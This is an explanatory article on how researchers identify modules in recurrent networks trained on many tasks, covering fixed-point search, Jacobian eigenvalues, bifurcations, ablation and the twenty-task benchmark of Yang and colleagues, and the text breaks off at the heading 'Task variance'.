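# Modules in multi-task recurrent networks and how fixed-point analysis finds them

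## Recurrent networks, multi-task training and what counts as a module

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple units whose activity at each time step depends on their activity one step earlier and on the current input. This feedback lets the network retain information about an input after it ends, and neuroscientists use such networks to model how populations of neurons remember and decide. Most earlier models learned one task each. More recently, researchers have trained single networks on many tasks, partly because training an animal on many tasks takes a lot of time and effort. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, describe these multi-task networks as a kind of "model organism" for flexible control.

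A network that learns many tasks may build separate parts for what the tasks have in common, such as remembering a direction. Whether someone inspecting the network unit by unit could miss those parts depends a good deal on what counts as a part.

### The network and its update

Most of the multi-task studies use the same simple rule to compute the next state of the network from the present one:

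h(t+1) = (1 − g) h(t) + g · s( W_rec h(t) + W_in u(t) + b )

h(t) is the list of all unit activities at time step t, and u(t) is the list of inputs. The matrix W_rec holds the weights between units, W_in holds the weights from the inputs to the units, and b gives each unit a constant bias. The activation function s turns each unit's summed input into a new drive, and g is the ratio of the simulation's time step to the units' time constant. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) set g to 0.2, so each unit keeps 80% of its old activity at each step and takes the remaining 20% from the new drive. They add noise to the input of s during training and switch it off when they analyse the network.

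The output is a linear readout of the state, z(t) = W_out h(t) + b_out. Training adjusts all the weights and biases by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between z and a target output.

If the drive to a unit fell to zero, its activity would be multiplied by 0.8 at each step, leaving about a third of it after five steps and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of it after eighty. With the common time step of 20 milliseconds, eighty steps last 1.6 seconds, which is the longest memory delay in the tasks of Driscoll and colleagues. The slow decay of single units therefore cannot hold a memory over that delay. The memory has to come from W_rec, that is, from units that keep one another (or themselves) active.

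Two activation functions are common in this literature, softplus and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Softplus, s(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), is close to zero for strongly negative x and close to x for large positive x. It is never negative, so a unit's activity can be read as a firing rate. Tanh ranges from −1 to 1. The choice of function affects how easily a unit can be kept out of a computation. A strongly inhibited softplus unit sits near zero and hardly responds to further input, whereas a tanh unit at zero is at the steepest point of its curve and responds most strongly.

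### State space and its projections

With N units, h(t) is a point in an N-dimensional state space, with one axis per unit. Over a trial, the point traces a trajectory through this space. The networks of Driscoll and colleagues mostly have 128 or 256 units, so nobody can look at the trajectory directly.

The usual remedy is principal component analysis. One collects the states from many trials and time steps, computes how the activities of the units vary together (the covariance matrix), and keeps the eigenvectors of that matrix with the largest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors are perpendicular axes, each explaining, as *Multiregion neuronal activity* puts it, "as much variance as possible". In recordings from many brain areas, a few such axes account for most of the variance in the activity of hundreds of neurons. *Adjoint propagation of error signal through modular recurrent neural networks*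 uses the same method on an artificial network to reduce each state from 1,024 numbers to three.

A plot of the top two principal components shows the directions in which the network's state varies most, which may not be the ones that matter most for the task. In a network with 256 units, trajectories that seem to meet in the plot may be far apart in the other 254 dimensions. Driscoll and colleagues therefore report how much of the variance in each part of a trial the top two components capture, and in many plots they take the third axis from the readout weights. The readout weights matter because a 256-unit network with three outputs has at least 253 independent directions along which the state can move without changing the output. The network can store a remembered angle along those directions until it has to respond.

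### A shared family of tasks

Many of the experiments use tasks from a set of twenty that Yang and colleagues published in 2019. They are modelled on laboratory tasks in which an animal watches a screen and responds with an eye movement. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) and *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) both use this set.

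Driscoll and colleagues' version has fifteen tasks and twenty inputs. One input is a fixation signal, which in most tasks is 1 while the network must wait and 0 when it must respond. Four inputs carry the stimuli. Each of two stimulus channels, or modalities, presents an angle θ on a circle with a strength A, encoded as A sin θ and A cos θ. The remaining fifteen form a one-hot rule input, in which the entry for the current task is 1 throughout the trial and all the others are 0. The rule inputs for different tasks don't overlap, so the input doesn't indicate which tasks are related. If the trained network treats two tasks as related, it learned to do so from what the tasks require.

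Other versions have more inputs. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* feeds each stimulus through a ring of 32 input units, each tuned to its own direction, and has 83 inputs in total. Driscoll and colleagues gave up the rings to make the analysis easier, but they had to drop five of the twenty tasks because a single pair of numbers cannot present two stimuli in one modality at the same time.

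The network has three outputs: a fixation output, sin φ and cos φ, where φ is the response direction. A trial counts as correct if φ lies within 18 degrees of the target and the fixation output has not dropped below 0.5 too early.

Each trial falls into task periods, stretches during which the input stays constant apart from noise. A trial of the task MemoryPro, with a stimulus at 60 degrees, runs like this:

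- Context, 300 to 700 milliseconds. The fixation signal and the MemoryPro rule input are on, and there is no stimulus.
- Stimulus, 200 to 1,600 milliseconds. One modality carries the pair (0.87, 0.5), multiplied by the strength A.
- Memory, 200 to 1,600 milliseconds. The stimulus goes off. The input is now exactly what it was in the context period, so the angle survives only in the state.
- Response, 300 to 700 milliseconds. The fixation signal drops to 0 and the network must output (0.87, 0.5), the direction of the stimulus.

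The durations vary at random from trial to trial, which keeps the network from timing its answer.

MemoryAnti differs only in the rule input and the target. After the same stimulus, the correct response is the opposite direction, 240 degrees, or (−0.87, −0.5). A network could reverse the direction when the stimulus arrives and remember 240 degrees, or remember 60 degrees and reverse it at the end. The task definition allows both solutions, but which one the network uses determines which parts the two tasks could share. With the first solution, the tasks can use the same memory and response, and need to differ only while the stimulus is on.

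In IntegrationModality1, two stimuli appear one after the other in modality 1, with a memory period between them and a short memory period after the second. The network must respond in the direction of the stronger stimulus. If the first stimulus is at 60 degrees with strength 1.1 and the second is at 200 degrees with strength 0.9, the correct response is 60 degrees. The network has to remember the first stimulus's strength as well as its angle, then compare the two strengths. The family also includes tasks with an immediate response, tasks in which one modality is a distraction, and tasks that require judging whether two stimuli match.

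The same task can have different names in different papers. Eckstein and Srinivasan, for instance, take their tasks from Yang and colleagues' set but use the names given by Driscoll and colleagues.

| What the trial requires | Driscoll and colleagues | Original twenty-task set |
|---|---|---|
| Respond towards a stimulus that stays on | DelayPro | Go |
| Respond towards a remembered stimulus | MemoryPro | Dly Go |
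| Respond opposite to a remembered stimulus | MemoryAnti | Dly Anti |
| Compare two successive stimuli in modality 1 | IntegrationModality1 | Dly DM 1 |

Task names use "delay" inconsistently. Driscoll and colleagues use it when the stimulus is still present, whereas in the original set it means that the stimulus has gone. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) follows the older usage, with "delayed-response pro" referring to a remembered direction.

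### Clustered or not, compositional or not

Before analyzing their networks, Yang and colleagues distinguished two properties. A network is clustered if its units fall into groups, each active in its own subset of tasks. It is compositional if it handles a task by combining pieces that other tasks also use. For example, it might handle MemoryAnti by combining a memory piece with an "opposite" piece. Either property can occur without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

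A network with random connections might mix stimuli and rules so thoroughly that every unit takes part in every task and no component is reused, which makes it neither clustered nor compositional. A network with a separate group of units for each task is clustered but not compositional, because the tasks share nothing. A network is both if it has one group of units for memory and another for reversing a direction, and uses each group in every task that needs it.

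A network can be compositional without being clustered. Yang and colleagues get such a network by linearly mixing the activity of one that is both. For example, suppose unit 1 carries a quantity a, which task A needs, and unit 2 carries a quantity b, which task B needs. Rotating the activity by 45 degrees makes unit 1 carry (a + b)/√2 and unit 2 carry (a − b)/√2. The rotation preserves the information and the distances between states, but each unit now responds in both tasks, so someone who examines the units one at a time will conclude that the network has no parts.

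### Three things the word "module" can mean

In the rotated example, the module for task A is the diagonal direction between the two unit axes, which does not coincide with any unit. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) gives a definition of modules that covers this case and has three levels of strictness. At each level, the goal is to find a matrix Q that re-describes the state h as Qh, so that one block of the new coordinates serves task A, a second serves task B, and a third holds the rest. At the strictest level, Q may only reorder the units, so the modules are groups of units. At the next level, Q may be any rotation, including those combined with a reflection. At the loosest level, Q may be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions far more than others. Without that limit, Q could separate two directions that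 are almost the same. Every reordering is a rotation in this sense, and every rotation is invertible, so tasks that separate at one level also separate at the looser ones. The important result is therefore the strictest level at which the tasks separate.

Modules made of directions, or subspaces, also occur in animal brains. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded neural activity from monkeys that switched between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces carried task information across tasks.

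Driscoll and colleagues use a different concept, the dynamical motif, which is the pattern of motion around a set of fixed points (states that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant) that carries out one computation, such as storing an angle. A motif describes how activity moves, rather than where it lies, as a subspace does. Activity in two tasks could occupy the same plane of state space but move differently, with one task holding an angle steady and the other pushing the state to one side or the other of a boundary. Overlapping subspaces therefore suggest a shared motif without proving it. Reuse doesn't guarantee separability either. A motif that serves five tasks counts as a module, in the sense relevant here, only if one can disrupt it and leave other computations intact.

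### What a unit responds to, and what breaks without it

The easiest evidence about modules to collect is selectivity, meaning which tasks or stimuli change a unit's activity. This evidence is correlational, and it can overstate or understate a unit's importance. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.66 between how active units are and how much the network relies on them, but many highly active units matter little. In older work summarised by *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), Morcos and colleagues switched off units in trained networks and found that a unit's selectivity for a class did not predict its contribution to generalization.

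The more direct test is ablation, which means switching a part off and seeing on which tasks performance drops. Ablating units is also called lesioning. Driscoll and colleagues lesion a whole group of units by setting their output to zero for the entire trial. To ablate a subspace, Saha and colleagues apply Q at every time step, set one block of coordinates to zero and map the result back.

The choice of which part to remove still matters. In the two-unit example, silencing either rotated unit corrupts both a and b, but removing the diagonal direction deletes only a. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. Removing a single unit that visibly tracked the difference between function words and content words changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, the measure of its prediction error. Removing the corresponding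 direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size, so an experimenter who tested only the unit would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the distinction.

An ablation that ruins task A and spares task B is weak evidence of a module by itself, because A may just be more fragile, so that any damage would show there first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs A and spares B, and a different lesion impairs B and spares A. The textbook example, used in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is damage to Broca's area, which impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs speech comprehension. Saha and colleagues make the double dissociation their criterion for a module. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word more strictly, requiring modules to be innate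 and hard-wired, among other things. Researchers don't apply those requirements to a network that started from arbitrary weights.

Even so, the test has critics. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which double dissociations arose in distributed networks that had no separable components in any strong sense. Given enough possible lesions and enough pairs of tasks, some pair will show a double dissociation by chance. The result deserves more weight when the experimenter chose the parts beforehand, for reasons other than the damage they cause, and when the pattern recurs in newly trained networks. A double dissociation also doesn't identify the mechanism. Driscoll and colleagues make this point about the lesions in the original twenty-task study, which established that tasks with a common computation failed together, but not why.

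## Finding fixed points: the method and two early examples

Explaining why two tasks fail together after a lesion requires following how the network's state changes over time. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) suggested starting with fixed points, the states at which the network stays still. They hypothesized that these points, and the motion close to them, would explain much of how a trained network does its task.

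Fixed points are useful because a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear system near them. With a constant input u, the network's state updates as h(t+1) = F(h(t), u), and a fixed point h* is a state that satisfies F(h*, u) = h*. If the state starts at a small displacement δ from h*, its displacement one step later is approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the unit activities, evaluated at h*. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of J therefore approximately determine how the network behaves near h*, even if it has several hundred units.

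Running the network until its state stops changing finds only the fixed points that attract nearby states, and running the update backwards finds those that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Saddles are worth finding because those with only a few repelling directions accounted for much of the interesting behaviour in Sussillo and Barak's networks.

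### The search

The procedure turns the problem into a minimisation. Define

q(h) = ½ |F(h, u) − h|²

This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, and it is zero only at a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where F is the velocity itself and q is ½|F|², the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. They note that the technique carries over to discrete updates without difficulty; the step F(h, u) − h then takes the place of the velocity, as in the formula above. The search then goes as follows:

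1. Choose a constant input and switch off the noise. For the tasks described earlier, this is the input of one task period, including the rule input.
2. Run the trained network on ordinary trials and pick a few hundred of the states it passes through.
3. From each of these states, adjust h to reduce q, leaving the weights alone.
4. Keep the end points where q is below a chosen tolerance, and merge those that are too close together to be different points.
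5. Compute J at each remaining point and find its eigenvalues.

A 256-dimensional space is far too large to search evenly, so the second step directs the search to the region the network uses during the task.

The choice of input depends on the question. For a memory task with brief input pulses, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero because they wanted to know what the network does between pulses. For a network that produced sine waves at a frequency set by a constant input, they left that input on because the network's fixed points did not exist without it.

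The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(F(h, u) − h), where I is the identity matrix. It vanishes at every fixed point, but it can also vanish where the state is still moving, so the search may get stuck in a local minimum. Sussillo and Barak keep these points if the motion there is slow enough. Around a slow point, the linear approximation has an extra term for a small constant drift. The approximation holds in a ring-shaped region, far enough from the point that the linear term is larger than the drift, but close enough that it is also larger than the effect of F's curvature.

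Researchers can use existing software to run the search. Golub and Sussillo released the *FixedPointFinder* toolbox in 2018 for networks built in TensorFlow, and it now also supports PyTorch. The canns library offers a similar tool for networks built with JAX and BrainPy.

### What the eigenvalues mean

For the standard update, the Jacobian is

J = (1 − g) I + g S W_rec

where S is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each unit's activation function at its current input. The weights in W_rec are the same in every task. A rule input can therefore change the local dynamics only through S, by moving units to steeper or flatter parts of their activation functions. That is enough for one set of weights to support quite different behaviour in different tasks.

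Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. The displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows if the magnitude is above 1. If the eigenvalues are a complex pair, the state also rotates around the point. In continuous-time papers, the threshold is a real part of 0, so an eigenvalue "close to zero" in those papers corresponds to one close to 1 here.

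At a point attractor, every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1 and all nearby states flow in. A network can use several point attractors to store one item from a discrete set. A saddle has at least one eigenvalue above 1 in magnitude and at least one below. If only one is above, the states that flow into the saddle form a surface with one dimension fewer than the state space. States on either side of this surface move off in opposite directions, so it can serve as a decision boundary.

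To remember a quantity that varies continuously, the network needs fixed points that lie right next to each other. In a line attractor, these points form a line. A displacement along the line neither grows nor shrinks, so one eigenvalue is 1, and the rest are smaller. The network can add up evidence by moving along the line and will hold the total when the evidence stops. A ring attractor is a line closed into a loop, so it can represent an angle. A network that performs MemoryPro could store 60 degrees at one position on the ring and 240 degrees at the opposite position.

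Trained networks only approximate these shapes, which is enough for their tasks. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, a displacement takes about 100 steps to shrink to 37% of its original size. At 20 milliseconds a step, that is about two seconds, longer than the longest memory delay in Driscoll and colleagues' tasks. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, it takes only about 0.2 seconds.

### A memory with one unit

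A network with a single unit already shows most of this. Let

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + b)

The unit excites itself with a weight of 2, and b stands for a constant input. The Jacobian is now a single number, the slope of the right-hand side. With b = 0 there are three fixed points. At 0 the slope is 2, so this point is unstable. At about +0.96 and −0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so both are stable.

At h = 0.5, the next state would be tanh(1), or about 0.76, which makes q about 0.034. From there, both the network and the search move towards +0.96. From h = 0.3, the network still climbs towards +0.96, through 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92, but q falls in the other direction, so the search ends at the unstable point. The dividing line for the search is at h ≈ 0.44, where the update's slope is exactly 1 and q has a peak. The search can therefore find unstable points, which the running network moves away from.

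The unit works as a one-bit memory. Suppose it sits at −0.96 and a pulse raises b for one step. A pulse of 1.9 takes it to about −0.015, just short of the unstable point, and it returns to −0.96. A pulse of 2 takes it to about +0.08, and it then moves to +0.96 and stays there.

If b stays up instead of returning to zero, the fixed points themselves move. The table gives their positions, with the slopes in brackets.

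| b | Lower stable point | Unstable point | Upper stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 (0.17) | 0 (2.00) | 0.96 (0.17) |
| 0.3 | −0.91 (0.35) | −0.31 (1.81) | 0.98 (0.09) |
| 0.533 | −0.71 (1.00) | −0.71 (1.00) | 0.99 (0.05) |
| 0.6 | none | none | 0.99 (0.05) |

At b ≈ 0.533 the lower stable point merges with the unstable one, and beyond that value both disappear. The unit then always settles at the upper point. A change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation, and this kind is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. Driscoll and colleagues apply the same idea to trained networks by moving the input in small steps from one task condition to another.

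Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, proved that folds of this kind occur in trained networks. Their networks solve puzzles by repeatedly updating a state while the puzzle stays fixed as input, and they sometimes settle at an attractor that represents a wrong answer. For small networks trained on 4×4 Sudoku, computer-assisted proofs showed that continuously changing the input makes such an attractor collide with an unstable fixed point and vanish. For larger networks, the evidence is numerical. But changing the input doesn't always free the network. In one of the larger Sudoku networks, 37 altered inputs led to the right answer from a fresh start, but none did when the network started from its earlier wrong state.

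Bifurcations also happen when a weight changes. If the unit's weight on itself were below 1 (with b = 0), the only fixed point would be 0, and the unit would have no memory. As training raises the weight past 1, that point becomes unstable and two stable ones split off from it. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) studied networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged. They proved that some bifurcations during training make the gradient explode and others make it vanish, which helps explain why the training error of recurrent networks can jump.

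### Three bits in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak's main example of a discrete memory is a network with 1,000 tanh units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time, with an occasional pulse of +1 or −1. Each output has to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs, so the network must be able to hold any of eight combinations of signs.

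Sussillo and Barak started their search from 600 states, taken from trials that covered all the transitions between memories, and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Two have four unstable directions each and, as far as they could tell, no obvious use. The other 16 are saddles with one unstable direction each. When they started the network just to either side of a saddle, it settled into one memory or another.

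To check that the network uses the saddles, they picked the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (+1, −1, −1) and varied the size of the input pulse between 0 and 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to the saddle and then crossed into the new memory, much as the single unit does between pulses of 1.9 and 2. The test covers one transition and manipulates the input instead of the saddle, but it is better evidence than a picture of fixed points lying between attractors.

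The outputs behave like three independent switches, but the network's dynamics do not separate cleanly into three one-bit memories. Three independent copies of the single unit would have 27 fixed points, since each copy could be at any of its three. Eight of these would be stable, 12 would have one unstable direction, six would have two, and one would have three. The trained network instead has 16 saddles with one unstable direction, and two points with more than three. Sussillo and Barak did not ablate anything, so their results leave open whether one could disrupt a single bit and spare the others.

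### One network, two contexts

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used the method to study how the brain ignores an irrelevant signal. They trained two monkeys to watch a cloud of coloured, moving dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex, where a common theory predicted that the irrelevant signal would arrive weakened or not at all. They found no evidence of such filtering for motion in either monkey. The irrelevant motion signal was nearly as strong as the relevant one, yet it hardly affected the choice. For colour, one monkey gave the same result and the other's data were ambiguous.

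The responses of single neurons did little to explain this. Most neurons responded to a mixture of choice, motion, colour and context. Some responded to only one of these, but they did not form a separate cluster.

The team then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and two context inputs, one of which was on in each trial. At the end of the stimulus, it had to output +1 or −1 to match the sign of the relevant signal. Both signals entered at full strength in both contexts.

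With the sensory inputs at zero and one context input on, the fixed-point search found a row of fixed points that approximates a line attractor. Evidence pushes the state along the line, and a stable attractor at each end represents one of the two choices. The other context has its own line, roughly parallel to the first but in a different part of state space, and the two lines never exist at the same time.

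This accounts for how the network adds up evidence, but not for how it ignores the wrong signal. A motion pulse initially moves the state along the line by about the same amount in both contexts. The difference comes afterwards, as the state relaxes back to the line. Two coordinates are enough to see how this can work. Let x be the position along the line and y the position in some other direction, and suppose that each step does the following:

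- in the motion context, x becomes x + y/2 and y becomes y/2;
- in the colour context, x becomes x − y/2 and y becomes y/2.

A motion pulse puts the state at (0.5, 0.5). In the motion context, the state then moves to (0.75, 0.25), then to (0.875, 0.125), and ends up at (1, 0). In the colour context, it moves to (0.25, 0.25), then to (0.125, 0.125), and ends up back at (0, 0), where it was before the pulse. A colour pulse puts the state at (0.5, −0.5), from which it ends up at (1, 0) in the colour context and at (0, 0) in the motion context.

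This is because the sum x + y never changes in the motion context, and the difference x − y never changes in the colour context. Once y has decayed to zero, x equals the sum or difference that the pulse supplied. Mante and colleagues call the corresponding direction the selection vector, which in this example is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. It is the left eigenvector of the Jacobian for the eigenvalue that marks the line, while the right eigenvector points along the line. In the trained network, the selection vector aligned with the relevant input and was perpendicular to the irrelevant one along the whole length of each line.

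The network has weaknesses as a model of the cortex. For example, its sensory signals last as long as the stimulus, while in the monkeys they faded before the dots went off. However, Sahani and colleagues later fitted linear dynamics to prefrontal recordings from monkeys making context-dependent decisions, and their models captured the responses accurately. Such fits would be expected if cortical activity stayed close to a line of this kind, but other arrangements could produce them too.

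Mante and colleagues also trained two variants of the network. One learned only from strong stimuli without noise, so it did not have to add up evidence over a long time. It developed a saddle instead of the line, and its state moved quickly to one choice or the other. The second variant was trained to produce a growing urgency to decide. It had one attractor per context and a curve of slow points along which the state drifted towards it. Both variants select the relevant input in the same way as the original network. Two networks, or two tasks in one network, may therefore have different fixed points because their training requirements differed, even though the underlying computation is much the same.

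The two lines are hard to classify as modules because they could be two separate structures, or a single structure that the context input shifts from one place to the other. Fixed points at the two context settings alone are not enough to tell which.

### Points that the search misses

The procedure is not guaranteed to find every fixed point. For the three-bit network, the equations imply that the list of 26 is incomplete. With zero input and no bias terms, the state in which every unit is at zero must be a fixed point, and every other fixed point must have a mirror image with all signs reversed. The total is therefore odd, so the search missed at least one. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem, from topology, shows that more are missing. In a network like this, as long as no fixed point is exactly at a bifurcation, fixed points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd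 number by one. The single unit has two of the first kind and one of the second. The list for the three-bit network has ten of the first kind and 16 of the second, so at least seven are missing.

The missing points may well be irrelevant to the task, since the search concentrated on states that the network visits. But omissions can mislead a study of shared components, because if the search misses a fixed point in one of two tasks, the network can seem to perform them differently when it doesn't.

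*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that certain networks with a bounded range have at least one fixed point. The same argument covers tanh networks, but not softplus networks, because softplus has no upper limit. For example, a softplus unit that excites itself with a weight of 2 and has no other input has no fixed point, and its activity keeps growing.

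ReLU networks allow much stronger guarantees. Each unit is either on or off, so N units divide the state space into 2^N regions, and the update is exactly linear within each region. One can solve for the fixed point of a region's linear system and then check whether it lies inside that region. With 256 units there are about 10⁷⁷ regions, too many to try. When a solution falls outside its region, the SCYFI algorithm of Eisenmann and colleagues continues from the region where the solution landed, and in practice this reaches a true fixed point surprisingly fast. The points it returns are exact. It is less certain to have found all of them, because the proof of convergence assumes enough random restarts, and the stronger results on speed hold only under conditions on the weights.

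*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that, when a network's recurrent weight matrix has a low rank R, one can find every fixed point by solving a number of linear systems that grows only as N^R, where N is the number of units. For 256 units and rank 2, that is about 65,000 small systems.

More recent work extends the exact approach. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) adapts SCYFI to continuous time. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025), Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues start from the saddles that SCYFI finds and trace the surfaces along which trajectories flow into them. This gives the boundaries between attractors as well as the fixed points. Earlier methods for finding such surfaces work only in about five dimensions or fewer.

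All of this relies on piecewise-linear units, but the multi-task networks in the literature mostly use softplus or tanh. For smooth networks, Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, follow curves through state space along which the update always pushes the state in one fixed direction or its opposite. Every fixed point lies on such a curve, but the curve may have several separate pieces, and following it from a starting point reaches only the piece containing that point. Most studies of smooth networks still check for missed fixed points by running the search from many more starting states and seeing whether new ones turn up.

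### How slow is slow enough?

Researchers set the tolerance on q by judgement, and their choices differ by many orders of magnitude. Sussillo and Barak used a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ for the three-bit memory. The default in canns is 10⁻¹². *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a point as fixed if the squared step is below 10⁻¹⁰. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) ranks points by speed in part of its analysis, starting from 1,000 states in each memory period and keeping the 100 slowest points.

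These numbers are hard to compare, partly because some papers leave out the factor of ½. More importantly, in the standard update the step F(h, u) − h is proportional to g, so q is proportional to g². Reducing g from 1 to 0.2 makes q 25 times smaller but doesn't change the network's fixed points.

A strict tolerance can also discard slow points that matter. When b is 0.54 in the single-unit example, just past the bifurcation, the lower fixed point is gone, but near h = −0.71 the unit still moves by less than 0.004 per step, and q is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. A unit that starts at the lower end takes roughly 40 steps to pass through this slow region, or 0.8 seconds at 20 milliseconds a step, which is long enough to serve as a memory in many trials. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ includes this point, but a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ excludes it.

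Sussillo and Barak used the looser value for a network of 100 units that had to output the average of the last two input pulses. This task requires the network to hold two continuous values, and the slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, with two eigenvalues near zero in continuous time. The sheet contained only two true fixed points, so an analysis restricted to those would have missed how the network stores the two values. The state drifted along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a trial took about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter much.

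*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses a better criterion than a fixed tolerance. It requires the leftover motion at a slow point to be much smaller than the linear term for the displacements that actually occur, so the tolerance depends on what the point is supposed to explain.

### Changing inputs, cycles and long trajectories

The method assumes a constant input, but *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies it to an image classifier called the Continuous Thought Machine, in which the input to the recurrence changes at every step. Freezing the input at each step gives a series of fixed points. All of them attract strongly (the median largest eigenvalue magnitude is only 0.15), and the state follows them one step behind, so they describe the trajectory well even though the network never settles. A memory, with an eigenvalue near 1,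 would lag much further behind a moving fixed point. A constant input may also end before the state gets near its fixed point. In the tasks of Driscoll and colleagues, for example, a stimulus may last only 200 milliseconds, or ten steps.

A network may also settle into a cycle. If the single unit inhibits itself, with h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)), its only fixed point is 0, which is unstable. The unit settles into alternating between +0.96 and −0.96, but a fixed-point search would return only 0. SCYFI also finds cycles, because each state in a k-step cycle is a fixed point of the update applied k times. In a network trained on the voltage of a real neuron, it found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spiking.

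Even so, the unstable point inside a cycle can be informative. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. They found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, with exactly two unstable directions. The eigenvalues of the linear approximation at that point closely predicted the oscillation's frequency, although the trajectory stayed far from the point.

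The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which underlies the method, guarantees only that the linear approximation is qualitatively right in some neighbourhood of a fixed point, and only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. Line and ring attractors violate that condition by definition. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) note that this has not caused major trouble in practice, but they are more concerned about two other problems. Between fixed points, it is unclear which one to use for the approximation, and small errors add up over a trial until the linear prediction diverges from the network.

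Their remedy is to train a second system alongside the recurrent network. At each step, a small auxiliary network takes the current state and outputs a point near which to linearise. The second system then takes a linear step using the recurrent network's Jacobian at that point. The training objective penalises both systems' errors on the task, chosen points that are not fixed points, and any difference between the two systems' states. The result is a set of linear systems, with a rule for switching between them, that approximates the recurrent network throughout each trial.

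Smith and colleagues compared this with the standard method on the two tasks described above, training each system ten times. The new method's mean relative error was 0.036 on the three-bit memory, compared with 0.290 for the standard method, and 0.009 on context-dependent integration, compared with 0.385. The standard method had an advantage because it received the true state at every step and had to predict only the next one, whereas the new system ran through whole trials without being given the true state at each step.

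The drawback is that the extra penalties also affect the recurrent network. On the context task, the network still developed two line attractors and the selection vectors that Mante and colleagues describe, much like an ordinarily trained network. On the three-bit memory task, its fixed points changed, even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of a network that had already learned the task. To learn which components ordinary training produces, a researcher would have to search for fixed points after training, with the uncertainties that involves.

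## Networks trained on twenty tasks: groups of specialised units

To look for components, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a single network on all twenty tasks, measured how strongly each unit took part in each task, and then switched off groups of units that took part in the same tasks. They did not search for fixed points.

### One network, five families of tasks

Their main network has 256 softplus units and follows the standard update with g = 0.2. It receives 85 inputs: a fixation signal, a ring of 32 units for each of the two stimulus modalities, and 20 rule inputs. Its 33 outputs are a fixation output and a ring of 32 units that together indicate a direction. A response counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, twice the margin that Driscoll and colleagues later allowed.

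The tasks fall into five families.

| Family | Tasks | What the network must do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Go, RT Go, Dly Go | Respond towards a single stimulus: after a signal, at once, or from memory |
| Anti | Anti, RT Anti, Dly Anti | The same, but in the opposite direction |
| Decision-making (DM) | DM 1, DM 2, Ctx DM 1, Ctx DM 2, MultSen DM | Choose the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli |
| Delayed decision-making | The same five, with "Dly" in the name | Choose the stronger of two successive stimuli |
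| Matching | DMS, DNMS, DMC, DNMC | Respond only if two successive stimuli match (or don't match) in direction or category |

In DM 1 the stimuli appear only in modality 1, and in DM 2 only in modality 2. In the "Ctx" (context) tasks they appear in both, and the network must ignore one modality. In MultSen DM it must combine both. The comparisons are hard because the strengths are close, typically 1.01 and 0.99, and the input is noisy, so the network has to average it over time.

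During training the tasks came in random order, with Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2 appearing five times as often as each of the other tasks. Without these extra trials, the network got stuck on a strategy of adding both modalities and ignoring the context. That strategy is right about 75% of the time, because it succeeds on the half of trials where both modalities favour the same stimulus and on about half of the remaining trials.

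The trained network performed all twenty tasks well. It could store a direction for up to five seconds, 50 times the time constant of a single unit.

### Task variance

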